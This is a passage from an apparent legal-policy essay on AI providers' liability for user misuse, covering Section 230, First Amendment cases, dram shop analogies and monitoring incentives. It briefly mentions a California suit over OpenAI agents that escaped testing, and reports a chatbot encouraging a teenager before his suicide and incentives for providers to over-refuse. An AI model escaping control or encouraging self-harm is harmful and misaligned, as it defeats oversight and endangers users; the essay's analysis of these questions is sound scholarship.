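Abatement would also be simpler in California than in Florida. A judge could require OpenAI to test its agents in an environment with no route to the internet, watch them continuously and report escapes promptly. Like requiring a fence and security guard at a motel, these conditions would govern how the company runs its own premises, and they would not restrict what users may ask. Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, a California judge would have less reason than a Florida one to worry about regulating conduct in another state.

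A victory for California would help governments suing over misuse by establishing that a danger from AI can be widespread enough to interfere with a public right. It would not help them with the user's role in the harm, where most of their claims are weakest. Part of Bonta's case may even help OpenAI in Florida, because he describes the company as trying to reduce the risks of its publicly released models by building in safeguards, while Uthmeier accuses it of putting a dangerous product on the market without adequate ones.

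## Defences from speech law and Section 230

Most suits over misuse, unlike California's suit over OpenAI's escaped agents, concern what a model wrote rather than what software did. That gives the provider two defences that a bar doesn't have. Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The First Amendment protects speech from the government, and since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) it has also limited private tort suits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power to punish it.

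The two defences are hard to combine, because a company that relies on Section 230 has to say that the words were someone else's, while the First Amendment offers most to a company that claims them as its own. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a recommended feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own content under Section 230. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), other courts have refused to follow Anderson.

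### Who created the answer

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service therefore loses protection for whatever it helped to create, even if a user was also responsible for it.

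In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a flat-sharing website made users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, and gave them an empty box for comments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers to its own questions, but wasn't responsible for what users wrote in the box.

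A chatbot's user also starts with an empty box, but the model writes most of the text that follows. By this reasoning, the chatbot is itself the content provider, and Section 230 does not protect the company behind it. Brown sets out this argument in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* but calls the question hotly debated. Brown also reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees with the argument.

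Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who write about AI-generated advertising, make the opposing argument that a model's output depends on what the user asks for, and that the model works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Courts have often protected such "neutral tools". The law firm Crowell draws on Twitter v. Taamneh to compare a neutral system to a pipe that carries other people's posts. But the Supreme Court didn't decide Taamneh under Section 230, and Islamic State had made the videos in that case before Twitter carried them.

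I think the argument from prompts depends on how much the user supplied. If a stalker writes a threatening letter and asks a model to correct the spelling, the threat is almost entirely his. But if he asks how to find out where a woman lives and the model sets out a method, that method came from the model.

Providers can also argue that a model's words derive from its training data, which other people wrote. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers that this argument should fail where the model invented a falsehood. She also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and remain responsible for the result. Her first answer works less well for misuse, because dangerous instructions are often accurate and may appear in a textbook. Even in misuse cases, a provider would have the best claim to protection when its model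 quotes a web page word for word.

The developer of an open-weight model has a further difficulty in claiming Section 230 protection, because the statute covers services and software that give multiple users access to a server, and a person can run a downloaded model without one.

### Bouck v. Meta

The most relevant ruling so far is in Bouck v. Meta, where investors said they had lost money after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads for a penny-stock fraud. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tool to write some of the ad copy. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired the language but held that it was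 "still the creation of Meta".

On the same day he dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's software had spread ads the scammers wrote themselves. The difference between the two cases favours people suing over chatbots, because chatbots write content as well as distribute it.

Seeborg also held in Bouck that the investors didn't need a special relationship with Meta to establish a duty, because they alleged that it had done more than "sit idle". On notice, Meta argued that only software had reviewed the ads, but he replied that Meta had chosen to use software and so couldn't plead ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. Plaintiffs will still cite the ruling when an AI provider's software flagged a user's account but no employee read the flag.

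Bouck has limited weight as a precedent because it was a trial judge's ruling on allegations. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case under a federal law that bars certain state-law class actions over misstatements connected with securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by alleging that the misstatements were Meta's. Shooting and poisoning victims don't face the securities statute, but an allegation that defeats one defence could strengthen another in their cases too.

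No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of *Section 230 in an AI World* (2026), courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content. Many chatbot suits have gone ahead without much argument about Section 230. In Walters v. OpenAI, for example, a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes. In July 2026, Google failed to end activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

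Congress could settle the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). A lawyer told Fortune that without such a law he expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as they could, though Bouck is evidence against that prediction.

### Books, games and chatbots

In its November 2026 motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, McIntyre reported. If Judge Corley instead grants OpenAI's request to send the cases to British Columbia, the company will probably be unable to use this defence, because Canadian courts apply their own law on free expression.

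The leading case about books is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit held that products liability applies to a book as a physical object but not to the ideas in it. It also refused to make publishers check their authors' facts, citing "the gentle tug of the First Amendment".

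In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) thinks the same rule should cover most of what people ask chatbots. Tone worries that a company that could be held liable for every harmful use of an answer would block whole subjects, and people asking about medicines or wiring would lose useful information. The concern is reasonable, since a newspaper can review each sentence before publication and an AI provider can't.

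Winter is an imperfect precedent for OpenAI, however, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book it distributed, and a provider whose model composes the answer is closer to the author. The court also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like the charts.

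Unlike the victims in Winter, who were readers, those in James v. Meow Media (2002) were strangers, as they are in misuse cases. A 14-year-old had shot and killed three girls at a Kentucky high school, and their parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, holding that they could not have foreseen his reaction and that ideas aren't products. Courts reached similar results in cases over the Columbine shooting and a stabbing that a mother blamed on a game. The Supreme Court then held in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) that video games are protected speech. A state therefore generally can't forbid a shop to sell a violent game to a 15-year-old, though it can forbid the sale of beer.

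These companies sold the same game or film to everybody and never heard from the killer. A hosted model receives the user's messages and adapts its replies to them, so its provider may have had a warning that the game and film companies didn't. That difference matters most when the user described his plans and hardly matters when he asked ordinary questions.

An open-weight developer could argue that publishing the weights is itself speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is harder to make for weights, because people cannot read ideas from billions of numbers.

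### When words help a criminal

The First Amendment does not protect all harmful speech. In Weirum, the case about the radio station's race, the California Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment defence because the Constitution doesn't excuse a physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Later California judges have read Weirum narrowly. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), an appeals court refused to apply it to an Ozzy Osbourne song that a young man's parents blamed for his suicide, because the song, unlike the station's broadcasts, had not urged listeners to do anything at a particular time.

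Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997) is the best-known case against a publisher. A man hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son in Maryland, and Perry killed them and the boy's nurse. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, the publisher, for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not incite imminent lawless action, the Supreme Court's test for when advocacy can be punished. The Fourth Circuit reversed. It held that detailed instructions for murder are not abstract advocacy, and that a person who uses words to help someone commit a crime can be liable for aiding it. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

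In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Paladin made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use its manual. An AI provider is unlikely to concede this. The court also warned that the First Amendment may bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse information. Negligence claims rest on foreseeability, so Rice helps plaintiffs who accuse a provider of deliberately assisting a crime far more than those who accuse it of carelessness.

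Braun v. Soldier of Fortune (1992) is more useful for a negligence claim. The magazine ran a "gun for hire" advertisement, and a customer used it to hire a man who took part in a murder. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Florida, upheld an award to the victim's sons. The danger was apparent from the advertisement itself, without investigation. Commercial advertisements get less protection than other speech, but a judge could adapt this test of apparent danger to the Florida State University suits. A conversation that openly describes a planned shooting would meet it, but a series of questions that individually look harmless would not.

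Tone accepts that courts distinguish general information from informed collaboration, such as coaching a man through robbing a bank he has named, but doubts that a developer can know enough about each user to foresee the crime. This is a fair objection to liability for an answer that no staff member saw, but it is much weaker when staff had read the conversation.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

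In May 2025, the American judge Anne Conway considered the First Amendment defence for a chatbot. The case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages he asked what would happen if he came home to her right now, and the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He shot himself moments later. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), his mother's statement to a Senate committee, reproduces Conway's order on the companies' motions to dismiss.

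Conway made three rulings that matter for speech:

- *Users' rights.* Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its young male customers' right to equal treatment.
- *Output as speech.* She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The companies had pointed out that games and social media get protection without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt about whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model decides.
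- *Products.* The app could be a product where the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

Conway left the companies free to raise the First Amendment argument again with evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, overstated her ruling by announcing that the First Amendment "does not apply here" and that the outputs were not protected speech.

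Judge Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal the order early, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, Eric Goldman calls the second ruling plainly wrong because words strung together are speech, whoever produced them. He also thinks an app's defects can't be separated from its ideas, since discussing the defects requires discussing what the app does. He is probably right on the first point, and I expect an appeals court to treat most chatbot output as speech that users have a right to receive. This wouldn't end the suits, because the manual in Rice and the broadcast in Weirum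 were also speech. His second point is too sweeping, because a missing age check is a defect whatever the characters say. A court order requiring one might raise separate constitutional problems, though.

### Which claims the defences reach

The table gives my estimate of how well each defence would work for a hosted model. No appeals court has tested most of it.

| Claim | Section 230 | First Amendment |
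|---|---|---|
| The model gave accurate general information | Weak, unless it quoted someone else | Strong, as in Winter |
| The model coached a user who had described a crime | Weak | Disputed, as in Rice and Braun |
| The app lacked a safeguard | Usually weak | Depends on whether the safeguard restricts what users can read |
| The company kept serving a user it knew was dangerous | Fairly weak | Fairly weak |
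| The company failed to warn the police | Weak | Weak |

Section 230 has defeated some claims that a company kept serving a dangerous customer. In Herrick v. Grindr (2019), Herrick's former boyfriend used fake dating profiles to send strangers to Herrick's home, and a federal appeals court held that the statute barred most of Herrick's claims over Grindr's failure to stop it. But that harm came from profiles that Grindr showed to other users. A chatbot user's messages about a planned attack usually reach only the provider, so a claim over continued service needn't treat the provider as the publisher of those messages.

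A provider could invoke its users' First Amendment rights to challenge a rule that pushed it to exclude them. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. A duty to stop serving one person who has threatened to kill somebody is much narrower than that law. The duty would be more vulnerable to challenge if it required companies to exclude people for writing violent stories.

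A claim that a provider failed to warn the police involves even less of the provider's speech. In Doe v. Internet Brands, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a similar claim against the owner of a modelling website. A company could argue that a duty to report compels it to speak, but it would have to explain why states may require therapists to give the same kind of warning.

### Why plaintiffs compare the provider to a bar

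A dram shop plaintiff complains that the bar served a particular customer, and the drink matters only because it made him drunk. Someone suing an AI provider can likewise object to continued service rather than to anything the model wrote. The plaintiff in Joshi v. OpenAI, one of the Florida State University suits, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman his Glock had no safety. A gun manual might contain the same fact, so Winter is an obvious defence to a claim based on that reply alone. But her complaint also alleges that any thinking person would have concluded from his conversations, taken together, that he planned to hurt people, and it includes a count of negligent entrustment. If she is right, the company should have refused him even harmless help. Law360 reports that a widow suing over the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

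Judges may not accept this framing. When a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide after she watched the series *13 Reasons Why*, they argued that their claim concerned the recommendation software. The court dismissed the suit, reasoning that "Without the content, there would be no claim" (quoted in Tone). OpenAI can make the same argument against claims about continued service, because access to a chatbot injures a stranger only if its replies helped or encouraged the attacker.

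The plaintiff's best response is to argue that the company's fault lay in continuing to serve a user it knew was dangerous, and that the AI's replies are only evidence. The Supreme Court held in Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993) that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. By similar reasoning, a jury could read the chat logs to decide what the company knew and whether its service contributed to the harm.

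The claims that best avoid the speech defences have weaker arguments for a duty. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police avoids those defences almost entirely but has the weakest argument for a duty, while the claim that ChatGPT's replies urged an attacker on has the strongest and is the most exposed to the First Amendment. A claim that OpenAI should have stopped serving the user falls between the two. It is attractive where staff had already identified the user, but of little use where nobody had.

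## What each rule would lead providers to do

If reading flagged conversations makes a provider easier to sue, its lawyers may advise it to read fewer. Whether businesses respond to liability in such a calculating way is partly a factual question, and the best evidence on it comes from bars.

### What liability did to bars

*Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues) reviewed 11 studies of dram shop liability for the Community Guide, an American collection of public health evidence reviews. Six estimated the effect on deaths in alcohol-related crashes. The median estimate was a 6.4% fall, with a range of 3.7% to 11.3%. In a state with 500 such deaths a year, a 6.4% fall would save 32 lives.

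Ten of the studies compared American states over several years and used statistical models to separate the effect of liability from that of other policies, such as the drinking age. This is a reasonable design, because nobody can assign laws to states at random. But most of the studies cover the same states in the 1980s and early 1990s, so they aren't 11 independent tests. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. One study put the fall at exactly the median, 6.4%, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 12.9%, according to The Community Guide's evidence table, *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*.

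Liability had less effect on drinking itself. Two studies of binge drinking found declines of 1.2% and 2.4%, which could be due to chance. One of them also found that the odds of drinking and driving were about 4% lower in states with liability, perhaps because staff kept serving drinks but called more taxis for customers.

Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, studied Texas, where bereaved families brought two widely publicised suits against alcohol sellers, in January 1983 and November 1984. They counted single-vehicle night-time crashes that injured someone, since their drivers have often been drinking. These crashes fell by 6.5% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second.

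Both falls in Texas crashes began when the families sued, years before the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a bar could be liable. Part of the effect then wore off. The study covered only one state, and its comparison figures for the other 47 contiguous states covered only fatal crashes, so other changes in Texas may account for some of the fall. If AI companies react as Texas bars apparently did, the pending suits may already be changing their behaviour, whatever the judges decide, and the change may weaken as publicity fades.

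Liability may also lead owners to train their staff. In December 1986, Oregon became the first state to require training for all alcohol servers, and three years later more than half of its servers and managers had taken the course. Holder and Wagenaar's *Mandated Server Training and Alcohol-Involved Traffic Crashes* found statistically significant falls in single-vehicle night-time crashes. But because the training was compulsory, this is better evidence for a direct requirement than for the threat of a lawsuit.

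The evidence on policing is thinner. Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies of stricter enforcement of the ban on serving drunk customers, with conflicting results. A later study, *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018), compared drinking in New Mexico before and after the state tightened enforcement. Among people who binged in bars and other licensed places, the share who had eight or more drinks fell from 42.1% to 22.6%. The share hardly changed among people who binged at home or in other unlicensed places, which suggests that enforcement caused the drop. The drinking figures are self-reported.

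Most of the dram shop estimates describe laws that were more favorable to victims than many now in force. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on a legal study that traced how states eroded alcohol sellers' liability between 1989 and 2011, and the task force behind The Community Guide notes that many of the studies it relied on came before those changes were widespread. The 6.4% figure also combines states that required different degrees of knowledge from the seller, so it can't show whether a "knew" or "should have known" standard works better. A similar estimate for AI would be very hard to produce, because violent attacks by chatbot users are too rare for anyone to detect a 6% fall.

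### Five rules and an invented provider

In an example with invented figures, users of a provider's hosted model do $100 million of harm to strangers each year. Monitoring users would cost $40 million a year and cut the harm to $30 million. The total cost to society would fall from $100 million to $70 million, so the provider ought to monitor. We assume for now that every victim entitled to damages sues and recovers in full. We also assume that the remaining $30 million of harm comes from users whom the monitoring flagged and the staff then handled carelessly.

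| Rule | Yearly cost to a provider that monitors | Yearly cost to one that doesn't | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $40 million | Nothing | Not monitoring |
| Liability on actual notice | $70 million | Nothing | Not monitoring |
| Liability on constructive notice | $70 million | $100 million | Monitoring |
| Strict liability | $70 million | $100 million | Monitoring |
| Nuisance abatement | $40 million | Nothing until a court orders monitoring | Waiting for the order |

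Under a rule of *no liability*, the provider saves $40 million by not monitoring, and strangers bear the harm. A real company would still have some reasons to monitor, such as its reputation and pressure from governments. OpenAI, for example, consulted experts on its criteria for police referrals before anyone sued it over Tumbler Ridge, though it was already facing other suits.

*Actual notice.* This rule gives the provider the worst incentive of the five. If it monitors, it spends $40 million and acquires the knowledge that makes it liable for the other $30 million. Even if its staff handled every flagged user well and it owed no damages, it would still be $40 million worse off than if it had not monitored. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that a company chose ignorance when it can say it was protecting its users' privacy.

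As a compromise, a provider under this rule could let software refuse requests and close accounts without any employee reading the conversations. That would prevent some of the harm and leave the company with little actual notice, but no employee would know when to call the police.

Under a constructive notice rule, a provider is liable for harm it would have learned about through reasonable monitoring. If all the harm was preventable, a provider that didn't monitor would owe $100 million. If $30 million of the harm came from users who gave no sign of their plans, it would owe $70 million. In either case, a provider that monitored carefully would pay less, because its only cost would be the $40 million for monitoring.

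The weakness of constructive notice is that a jury has to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. A company unsure of the answer may monitor too much or concentrate on producing evidence that it monitored. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on state bills, calls the second danger "accountability theatre".

*Strict liability* gives the same result in the table as constructive notice. But if the last $30 million of harm could not have been prevented, a careful provider would pay $40 million under constructive notice and $70 million under strict liability. The extra $30 million wouldn't improve the provider's monitoring, though it might lead the provider to serve fewer people or answer fewer questions.

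In a nuisance abatement case, the court can specify the monitoring it requires, so providers don't have to guess. But the order comes only after a government has sued and won, and the harm continues until then. The owner of Holiday Liquor held out for about three years before the city sued. If a judge can also make the defendant pay into a fund, as Meta must in New Mexico, providers have less reason to wait.

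This analysis assumes that victims recover in full, which they rarely will. Some can't prove what caused the harm, and many who lose only money have no negligence claim. If victims recover half of their losses, then under constructive notice monitoring costs the provider $55 million ($40 million plus half of $30 million) and not monitoring costs $50 million, so the provider stops monitoring. When the recovery rate is below about 57%, even a well-designed rule gives the provider no financial reason to monitor unless successful victims receive more than their losses.

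### Whether lawsuits produce knowledge or suppress it

Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that liability brings out information about new risks. Her model is the drug industry, where manufacturers have to watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale, and injured patients' suits give them a further reason to do so. The regulator can then use the resulting information to tighten its requirements. Sharkey thinks AI needs this pressure even more because regulation in advance is still so limited.

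Sharkey applies the same reasoning to dangers that other people add to a product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a company had sold turbines without asbestos, and others later added parts that contained it. The US Supreme Court held that the company could be liable for failing to warn the workers who fell ill. Sharkey reads this as placing responsibility on the party that could most easily have prevented the harm. On that reasoning, a company that learns users are retraining its image generator on child abuse material might have to build in safeguards.

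Ramakrishnan, by contrast, expects the threat of liability to discourage testing. A company that tests its model for dangers creates documents that a plaintiff can use to prove causation, and to seek punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger. Drug companies test anyway because regulators require it. AI companies face much weaker requirements, and outsiders depend on these companies to discover the risks.

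Both effects are plausible, and the table suggests when each would dominate. A company that must pay for dangers it should have found gains little by not looking. Sharkey's drug makers are in that position because they have a duty to keep testing. But the company in her image generator example already knows of the danger, and a rule that held only such companies liable would produce the silence that Ramakrishnan fears.

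Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a tort suit pay extra damages if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. This would do little under a pure actual-notice rule, because a company that never looked for harm would seldom lose the tort suit. The penalty therefore has to accompany a rule under which companies can lose without actual notice.

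Suits can also inform the public. In a negligence case, a plaintiff has to uncover what the company knew, what its staff advised and which precautions it skipped. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence of fault, except to support a claim for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which litigation deterred companies more through harm to their reputations than through the money they might have to pay. The Texas results fit this, as crashes fell when the suits made news.

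### The arithmetic of false alarms

A provider that monitors its users for planned violence would have to handle roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real attacker. Suppose that a service has 1 billion users, 1,000 of them planning violence, and that its software detects 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about 1 million. These assumptions are generous, since many attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot.

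Providers could afford to read the flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, the million flags would occupy about 80 full-time reviewers for a year. The bigger problem is that strangers would read the conversations of a million innocent people. Many of them will have been writing about depression, a violent marriage or a novel, and some people will stop confiding in the chatbot once they know that staff may be reading.

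How many flagged users would hear from the police depends mainly on the reviewers. If reviewers refer 90% of the real planners and 1% of the innocent users, the police will receive about 10,900 reports, of which 891, or one in twelve, will be real. If they refer only 0.1% of the innocent users, the police will receive about 1,900 reports, and nearly half will be real. Improving the reviewers' judgement may do more good than improving the software. Fewer mistaken reports could also prevent harm, because a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly.

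Liability encourages a company to flag more users, because a missed attacker can cost it millions of dollars while a wrongly flagged user usually costs it nothing. Suppose a more sensitive setting would detect 99.5% of users planning attacks instead of 99%, but double the false alarms. It would catch five more of them and expose another million people to review. A company liable only for missed attacks would have a strong financial incentive to choose that setting. Privacy suits, such as the proposed class action over outside reviewers, discourage excessive flagging, but users may never find out that a reviewer has read their chats.

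A jury could correct some of this under a negligence rule by finding that a reasonable company would have rejected the more sensitive setting. But the jurors will be considering one victim's death, and the million users won't be in court.

### Answers a provider would stop giving

Providers can reduce their liability by monitoring or, more cheaply, by refusing to answer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has good reason to make the model refuse far more often than it should. The same applies to code that most people want for innocent purposes but that could be used to attack a stranger's computer.

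Suppose an answer is worth $1 to each of 100,000 people and earns the provider one cent each time, and one person uses it to cause $50,000 of harm. Society gains $50,000 overall. Under strict liability the provider earns $1,000 and pays $50,000, so it will refuse to answer. Under negligence it can argue that answering was reasonable, and it should usually win.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil argues that negligence law focuses on missed precautions, not on whether a company should have undertaken a dangerous activity at all. A truck driver who takes a longer, prettier route puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would find him negligent for that if he drove with care. Weil also argues that scientists can't yet predict or prevent some model failures, so a victim may be unable to name a precaution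 the developer missed.

Weil's first argument has some force for misuse. If a provider offers free accounts without checking who opens them, a negligence suit would probably depend on how well it policed those accounts. Under strict liability, the provider would also have to consider whether unverified free accounts bring in enough business to cover the harm they lead to. The second argument is more relevant to models that go wrong on their own than to users who set out to do harm.

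Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can already find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining danger is too great. General strict liability for misuse would also produce results that few courts would accept. If a model taught someone to program and he used that skill to steal, for example, its developer would have to compensate the victims. Limiting strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities avoids that result, but someone then has to decide when the ability to find software flaws, which defenders also use, becomes unusually dangerous.

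Weil would deal with the lost benefits through public support, such as grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI that help outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that general support wouldn't change the decision about a particular answer. In the example above, a provider with a $10 million grant would still lose $49,000 by answering. A subsidy for each useful answer would work in principle, but nobody knows how to run one.

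A negligence rule also leads providers to refuse some requests unnecessarily, since defending even a weak suit costs more than the $1,000 the answer earned. Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss many of these claims early, but early dismissal ends some good claims before the victim has seen the company's records.

### The comparison with phone companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would go further and free many developers from liability for their customers' misuse. Ball, a policy analyst, compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone who loses money to a phone fraudster can't sue the phone company, because people use phones for so many purposes that holding the company liable for the bad ones would amount to making it pay for society's faults.

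Ball adds a thought experiment. In a world where humans still have the minds of apes, someone finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody would sell it.

The comparison with phone companies is a persuasive argument against liability for misuse in general, but a much weaker one against liability for a user the company has identified. A phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, and it doesn't usually know what he says. Ball also acknowledges that industries with this protection are often among the country's most heavily regulated. He would therefore give developers a safe harbour only if they accepted audits by a licensed private body, and would withdraw it for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

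Another objection is that juries would set the first safety standards for AI, in whatever cases happened to reach trial. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved. For example, a Chinese start-up built an AI agent called Manus partly on a model from Anthropic, a large American developer. Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone the agent injured, however small its part in the harm. Ball's proposal would avoid both problems for misuse but would leave some victims of ordinary carelessness with nobody to sue.

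In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed that AI companies and their customers divide risks by contract. A reader pointed out in a comment that a stranger has no contract with the company. If the law doesn't make a careless company pay, the stranger bears a loss that the company could have prevented far more easily.

### Harm too large to pay for

No liability rule can take more from a company than it has. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a hypothetical developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the table shows the cost of each to the developer under strict liability and to society.

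| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the developer can lose only $5 billion, so it picks the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule does better because a developer can escape liability by taking more care. That depends on how much care a jury would require. If a jury would accept the advanced programme, the developer would choose it, because it costs $50 million with no liability, while the basic one costs $60 million including expected liability. If a jury would accept only the comprehensive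 programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would stay with the basic one, so the stricter standard would produce less safety.

A company that has already caused a harm large enough to bankrupt it may take new risks before the judgment arrives, hoping to earn enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. In the same newsletter, Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent disasters, since managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks.

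Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases as a partial answer. A company whose model contributed to a contained incident would also pay some of the cost of the disaster its conduct had risked, while it still had the money to do so. A court would have to estimate how close the incident came to something far worse, which nobody can do with much confidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that the largest dangers need rules and inspections in advance.

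Insurance could help with harms of ordinary size. An insurer that charged less to providers with good monitoring would give them the same incentive to monitor as liability does, with less uncertainty. But if the insurer can't tell which providers monitor well, a fully insured provider pays the same premium either way and saves $40 million by not monitoring. Rammohan and colleagues suspected that insurance might weaken the effect of dram shop liability in the same way, but they found no evidence on the question.

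Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. Florida's and New Jersey's legislatures cut back bars' liability because of the cost of insurance, and a model with hundreds of millions of users is a much harder risk to price than a bar. Ball describes a wider crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers struggled to find affordable cover. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. By Ball's estimate, victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

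### Moving to models that nobody watches

A provider that has to monitor its hosted model can escape the duty by releasing the weights, because it then has no conversations to read. The hypothetical provider would save its $40 million a year but lose most of what it earns by selling access, so a company with many paying customers is unlikely to do this just to avoid lawsuits. A company that makes its money elsewhere has more reason to do it.

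Ramakrishnan and Ball make nearly opposite predictions about how liability would affect open-weight models. Ramakrishnan worries that it would favour them, since victims would struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Negligence law partly remedies this, because a jury can find the release itself careless, while strict liability adds no penalty for choosing the riskier kind of release. Ball thinks that any liability rule would in practice be strict for open-weight developers, however careful they were, because a plaintiff could always say that keeping the model on the company's servers would have been safer.

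Ball's prediction applies when the police find the model on the attacker's computer, and Ramakrishnan's applies when they don't. A jury could also answer Ball's objection by weighing the benefits of an open release, such as independent safety research, against the added danger, because the law doesn't require a company to choose the safest option regardless of its drawbacks.

Users can move as well. Someone who expects a hosted service to read and report his messages can download a model instead, and a person planning a crime has more reason than most to do so. Suppose that $20 million of the $70 million in harm that the invented provider prevents moves to open-weight models. Monitoring would then leave society only $10 million better off, and if more than $30 million moved, society would be worse off. The provider would still monitor, because it doesn't pay for harm done with someone else's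 model.

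## Choices in writing a liability statute for AI misuse

Legislatures wrote most of today's dram shop law. A legislature that wanted similar rules for AI would have to decide in advance many of the questions now before the courts, and it could borrow from several existing bills. The most detailed bills don't go as far as a dram shop act, because they don't make a provider liable for continuing to serve a customer it knew was dangerous.

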